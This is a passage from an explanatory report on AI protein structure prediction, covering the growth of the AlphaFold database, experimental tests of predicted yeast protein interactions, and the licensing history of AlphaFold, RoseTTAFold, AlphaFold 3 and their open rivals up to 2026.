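Some models suggested how the cell's machinery works. One shows three DNA repair proteins bound together, and suggests that two of them attach to one end of a growing filament made of the third, where they could help it lengthen. In UW Medicine's *Deep learning reveals how proteins interact*, Baker said the team had "recruited a village of expert biologists" to interpret the models. The press release also overstated the project's scope by describing it as modelling how "most proteins in eukaryotes interact" (eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants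 and fungi). Yeast alone has an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 direct interactions, so the 1,505 pairs would be about 4% to 8% of them.

### Breakthrough of the Year

In December 2021 Science named AI-powered protein structure prediction its Breakthrough of the Year. It also won the magazine's People's Choice poll, according to EMBL's *Artificial intelligence*. AlphaFold had been a runner-up in 2020, when it was already about as accurate. The main change since then was that other scientists could use it, along with a rival program from a university and a free database of predictions. By the time of the award, the database had doubled in size and more than 310,000 people had used it.

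Tabak says structure prediction was chosen because it promised to speed up both basic discoveries and the development of treatments. There was already good evidence for the first, but the second has taken longer. Kahn found in 2025 that AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery was still difficult to assess, although researchers had used it to identify two approved drugs that might work against Chagas disease, a tropical infection.

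Tabak also wrote that the new programs had fulfilled Anfinsen's prediction. This is only partly true, because neither program works from a protein's own sequence alone.

### From 350,000 predictions to 260 million

The expansion that DeepMind and EMBL-EBI had promised within months took about a year. In 2022 EMBL's *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* announced the expanded database, which held 214,683,829 predictions, roughly double the original target.

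An October 2025 update raised the total to 241,070,489. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, the partners added about 65.7 million predictions and removed 39.3 million, mostly to keep up with changes in UniProt. About 175 million models were unchanged, so the larger total doesn't mean the older predictions improved.

The database originally held only single protein chains. In March 2026 the partners, working with the chip company Nvidia and Seoul National University, added 1.7 million confident predictions of homodimers, complexes of two identical proteins. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* puts the computing at around 17 million hours of graphics-card time, far more than most laboratories could afford. The group had calculated 30 million complexes. Of these, 18 million were lower-confidence homodimers, which it planned to offer only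 as a list and a bulk download. It was still assessing the rest, which pair different proteins.

By September 2026, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed more than 260 million predictions, including some from other research groups. The newest include thousands of complexes from viruses that infect people. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues sorted their viral complexes into 1,598 groups by how the proteins fit together, and 471 of the groups resembled nothing in the Protein Data Bank. Experiments will have to show whether each of these is a new discovery or a shared error.

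AlphaFold's collection is no longer the largest. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, many of them from soil and ocean microbes. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report that the computational biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov sees the atlas as a supplement to AlphaFold's database, not a replacement.

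### Has prediction replaced experiments?

Researchers often use prediction for a first look at the shape of a single protein. Andrea Pauli, a biochemist in Vienna, says her team uses AlphaFold "for every project", Kahn reports. The team used it to help find a protein complex that sperm need to fertilise an egg. Finding out which proteins interact is a separate problem, and the yeast study has now been thoroughly tested.

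Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping*, tested all 1,505 pairs in living yeast. They attached each protein in a pair to one half of a genetic switch, which turns on a marker gene if the two proteins bind. The test misses most real interactions, detecting only 22% of a set of well-established pairs, but it gave no false positives among 198 random pairs. The results for the predicted pairs therefore need to be compared with those for the established ones.

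AlphaFold had given 969 of the pairs a contact probability above 0.95, and these tested positive at a rate not significantly different from that of the established pairs. The comparison set was small, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Pairs with lower probabilities tested positive less often, which suggests that the 2021 study's cut-off of 0.67 was too low.

However, Lambourne and colleagues found that only 30 of the 969 interactions were new, meaning that no earlier dataset contained them in any form. In their own laboratory screen of yeast, they found 1,880 interactions between different proteins, of which 1,382 were new.

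That ratio exaggerates the weakness of prediction. Humphreys and colleagues deliberately included pairs from earlier experiments, so only 254 of their 1,505 pairs could have counted as new. Lambourne and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, measuring how much each dataset added to the reliable interactions known when it came out. The predictions added 4% and the laboratory screen added 15%, about four times as much.

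A larger search of human proteins had a similar result. *Predicting protein-protein interactions in the human proteome* (2025) reports 17,849 predicted interactions from a screen of 200 million pairs, which used alignments seven times deeper than before. Lambourne and colleagues tested a sample and found most of the predictions reliable, but experiments had already detected 82% of the reliable ones. AlphaFold did worst on proteins that bind through a short, flexible stretch, which is how many undiscovered interactions may work. AlphaFold 3 didn't help in their tests on yeast, because it predicted interactions between some random pairs with high confidence.

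The switch test shows that two proteins bind but not how they fit together, and laboratories have determined structures for only about 8% of yeast's estimated interactions. Lambourne and colleagues calculate that the rest would take more than a century at the current pace. They therefore ran AlphaFold on the 1,637 interactions from their screen that had no known structure, and it produced confident models for 237. The 2021 search did not cover 171 of those pairs because they had too few related sequences.

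Kahn describes how two scientists at the University of Missouri combined AlphaFold's predictions with cryo-electron microscopy to work out the structure of apoB100, the very large protein at the core of "bad" cholesterol.

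## How open the releases were, from the 2021 licences to 2026

Scientists outside DeepMind and the University of Washington could do this work because both groups had released their programs. Both releases came with conditions, although DeepMind called its release open source and the university promised prediction "accessible to all" in its headline. In the summer of 2021, a drug company could legally use much less of either program than a university could.

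### Method, code, weights and predictions

A group that builds a protein structure prediction program can release four things separately: a description of the method detailed enough for others to build their own version, the program's code, the weights the code needs to produce useful output, and the predicted structures, which biologists can use without running the program. In December 2020 DeepMind had shared only part of its method. By 22 July 2021 it had released all four in some form.

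A network's "code" can mean the software that trains it or the software that runs it once it is trained. DeepMind described its July release as "an implementation of the inference pipeline", meaning software for running the trained network. DeepMind explained in its paper how it had trained AlphaFold, but anyone who wanted to retrain it had to write the training software themselves. OpenFold, a later project, provided that software in what its developers call a "faithful but trainable" copy of AlphaFold.

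The licences determine who can use the code, the weights and the predictions. GeekWire's summary of Service's July coverage is mostly about how accurate the two programs were and what they could predict, and Baker's remark to Science that the Seattle work built on DeepMind's advances is about the method. Neither covers who was allowed to use the releases.

Both groups released their code under standard software licences, Apache 2.0 for AlphaFold and MIT for RoseTTAFold. These let anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notices. DeepMind released its weights and predictions under Creative Commons licences. CC BY lets people reuse material for any purpose if they credit the source, while CC BY-NC rules out uses aimed mainly at commercial gain.

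| Item | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold code | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| AlphaFold weights, July 2021 to January 2022 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | no |
| AlphaFold weights since January 2022 | CC BY 4.0 | yes |
| AlphaFold database predictions | CC BY 4.0 | yes |
| RoseTTAFold code | MIT | yes |
| RoseTTAFold weights | Rosetta-DL licence | no, unless the company buys a separate licence |

### What came with AlphaFold's first release

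The setup instructions confirm that Kahn was wrong to say outsiders had to train the network themselves. A user installed Docker, a program for running packaged software, and ran a script that downloaded the sequence databases and the weights. The user then only had to give AlphaFold a file containing a protein's sequence.

The weights file's name includes the date 14 July 2021, the day before the release, so DeepMind almost certainly didn't add the file as an afterthought. It held ten sets of weights, five of them from the 2020 contest. DeepMind had trained the other five further so that they also estimated the likely error in the positions of a protein's parts relative to one another, which pLDDT does not measure.

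The size of the databases was the practical obstacle to running AlphaFold. The full download was 428 gigabytes, including 3.5 gigabytes of weights, and took up 2.2 terabytes once unpacked. DeepMind expected the download script to take 8 to 12 hours. It had tested the program on a cloud machine with 85 gigabytes of memory and an A100, a graphics card for data centres. A biologist with only a laptop could not meet these requirements, though a university computing department could.

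DeepMind also offered a notebook, a web page from which anyone could run a simplified AlphaFold on Google's computers. *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) recommended it a week after the release as the easiest way to predict the structure of a single new protein. The notebook used no known structures as templates and searched only part of the largest sequence database. When DeepMind tested it on several thousand recent structures, its predictions were almost as accurate as the full program's for many proteins, but much less accurate for a small fraction.

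Even with the code and weights, outsiders could not expect to reproduce every contest prediction exactly. DeepMind warned that results for a few proteins varied considerably from run to run and could change with the databases. The main example was the coronavirus protein ORF8, whose alignment looked quite different because laboratories had deposited so many coronavirus sequences since the contest. DeepMind therefore specified the database versions it had used and provided a setting to exclude templates newer than May 2020. With these, scientists could try to repeat the contest results and find out why a particular protein came out differently.

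### A drug company in August 2021

A company designing a drug to block a human enzyme could download the enzyme's predicted shape from the AlphaFold database, if it was there, and use it in the design as long as it credited the source. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* does not guarantee that such use won't infringe other people's rights, so the company would still have had to check for patents.

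If the company had altered the enzyme, or wanted one from a bacterium outside the 21 species in the first release, the database would not have helped. The company could have downloaded AlphaFold and built a product on its code, but the licence on the weights ruled out using them for a commercial project. DeepMind took the restriction to cover results as well. According to the notebook's licence text, its outputs were "for non-commercial use only" because they came from those weights. A company could therefore use AlphaFold's prediction of a human protein if it took the file from the database, but not if it produced the same structure by running the program.

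The Institute for Protein Design also allowed only non-commercial use of RoseTTAFold's weights, and the more accurate version required a licence for PyRosetta, a modelling package. UW Medicine's announcement that accurate prediction was "now accessible to all" fairly described the situation for academics, but not for industry.

Companies can now buy a licence to RoseTTAFold. The University of Washington's licensing office, UW CoMotion, bases the price on a company's total staff worldwide, not on how many will use the program, according to its page *RosettaDL*. The office doesn't negotiate the fee or the licence's wording. These are the terms in 2026, and the university may have offered different ones in 2021.

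A company's remaining option was to train the model itself. DeepMind had published its method, the structures in the Protein Data Bank were public, and the Apache licence let a company adapt the code. The company would still have had to write the training software and rent computers, and the Oxford student had estimated the computing cost at $25,000 to $200,000 for the final run alone. A drug company could easily have afforded that, though finding people who could do the work might have been harder. Kahn's statement was therefore close to the truth for companies, although the obstacle was a licence rather than a missing file.

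The restriction lasted about six months. Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, a record of edits to a copy of the code, shows the wording before and after DeepMind replaced CC BY-NC with CC BY. The same edit points the notebook to a new weights file dated 19 January 2022, and OpenFold also dates the change to that month. From then on, the company in the example could run AlphaFold on any sequence and sell what it made from the results.

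### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind, by then called Google DeepMind, shared less of its next system. On 8 May 2024, it announced AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company it had spun off. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins and include most drugs. Nature published the paper, which included a detailed description of the method but no code or weights.

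Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free server. It was for non-commercial research only, allowed ten predictions a day (later 20) and did not model proteins with potential drugs, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Their main objection was that publishing without the code or weights undermined reproducibility, according to Nature's coverage, extracted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. The server's limits made this a strong objection. DeepMind had said that AlphaFold 3 was 50% more accurate than earlier methods at predicting how proteins and ligands interact. Outsiders could not check this claim on new drug candidates, where it mattered most. At ten predictions a day, one user would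 have needed 40 days to test 400 complexes of the kinds the server did accept.

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, told Nature that the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". That concern explains why DeepMind kept out rival companies and drug-like molecules. It explains less well why DeepMind kept the code from universities, since it could have released the code to them on non-commercial terms from the start, as it had done with AlphaFold's weights in 2021.

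Some people wondered whether DeepMind was also worried about misuse. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a July 2024 opinion piece from ASBMB, points out that the company never gave this as a reason, though it did mention consulting 50 experts about possible risks. The piece adds that when DeepMind published AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, it released the source code and withheld only some parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. So even a real safety concern would not have required DeepMind to withhold everything.

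DeepMind soon gave way and promised an open-source version within half a year. It released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, six months and three days after the announcement. Open-source software can normally be used by anyone for any purpose, but these terms allowed only non-commercial use of the weights and outputs, and only by or on behalf of non-commercial organisations. The 2021 licence on AlphaFold's weights had restricted what people could do with them, whereas the new terms also restricted who could use them. A company scientist doing basic research with no product in mind could arguably have used the weights under the old licence, but not under the new one. McKay (2024), in *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*, adds that the terms also barred people from using the weights or outputs to train similar models.

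The code has since become freer. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* listed its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. In April, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, the form for requesting the weights, still listed a non-commercial licence for the code. Either the licence changed that spring or Google had not updated the form.

The weights are still closed to companies. Researchers have to apply for them, Google DeepMind decides "at its sole discretion" whether to grant access, and nobody may use a copy from any other source. These terms are stricter than AlphaFold's in August 2021, when the code was also open and the weights were also limited to non-commercial use, but anyone could download the weights without asking.

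### How quickly others caught up

After the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi guessed that academics would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold, and a friend guessed two. At the next contest, in 2022, no group stood out as AlphaFold had. Most groups modelled most of the single proteins well, and most of the best-scoring entries used AlphaFold in some way. The leading groups put much of their effort into finding more related sequences and trying different alignments, which helped with some of the hardest targets. Proteins with few known relatives remained difficult.

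The friend's guess of two years therefore looks about right, but the result does not settle who guessed better. The guesses were about how long academics would have taken by themselves, and by 2022 academics had been using DeepMind's own program for more than a year. The 2022 contest does show how fast a field can reach the leader's level when it has the code and the weights.

AlphaFold 3 was a rough test of what happens when companies can't use a model's weights. On 28 October 2025 a consortium led by AlQuraishi, now at Columbia University, launched OpenFold3. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes it as a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that companies can use to develop drugs. The OpenFold Consortium released all its software under Apache 2.0 and lets users retrain the model on their own data. The launch came almost 18 months after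 the announcement of AlphaFold 3 and a little under a year after the release of its code. The developers had a published method to follow throughout, so the delay reflects the time needed to rebuild a known design.

Biohub released ESMFold2 in May 2026 as fully open source, with no limits on commercial use. The program builds on a protein language model, a network that learns patterns from billions of sequences. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Biohub's researchers say that it outperforms AlphaFold 3 at predicting complexes, including antibodies bound to their targets. Biohub also used it to design antibodies and other proteins that bind to targets involved in cancer and immune disorders, and a high proportion worked in the laboratory. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, wants to know how well it handles proteins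 unlike any already known, because the first ESMFold was not especially good at them.

Companies had at least one more choice by July 2026. Toolome's *OpenDDE*, an entry in a directory of biology software, lists a preview version of a new program for predicting and designing structures, with its code under Apache 2.0.

Isomorphic Labs has moved ahead again with a model that it has kept private. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that developers of open-source tools have to guess how to match its results. Baker's laboratory was in a similar position after the 2020 contest, although Baek and colleagues had Jumper's talk to work from. Open programs seem to have caught up with AlphaFold 3, but they may not have caught up with the best current system.

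No company has yet mastered predicting how proteins change shape or how molecules bind to them. Moult says these problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet", as quoted in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members had left the company, while others had moved to Isomorphic or to other projects at Google, many of them more than a year earlier.

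The database and the server were still running, and Randolph expects the break-up to have little effect on the field because outside researchers have already reproduced and extended much of the work. People who already have AlphaFold's weights may keep using them and pass copies on under the CC BY licence, which DeepMind cannot withdraw as long as they follow its terms. But if Google stopped answering requests for AlphaFold 3's weights, new users would have no permitted way to get them.
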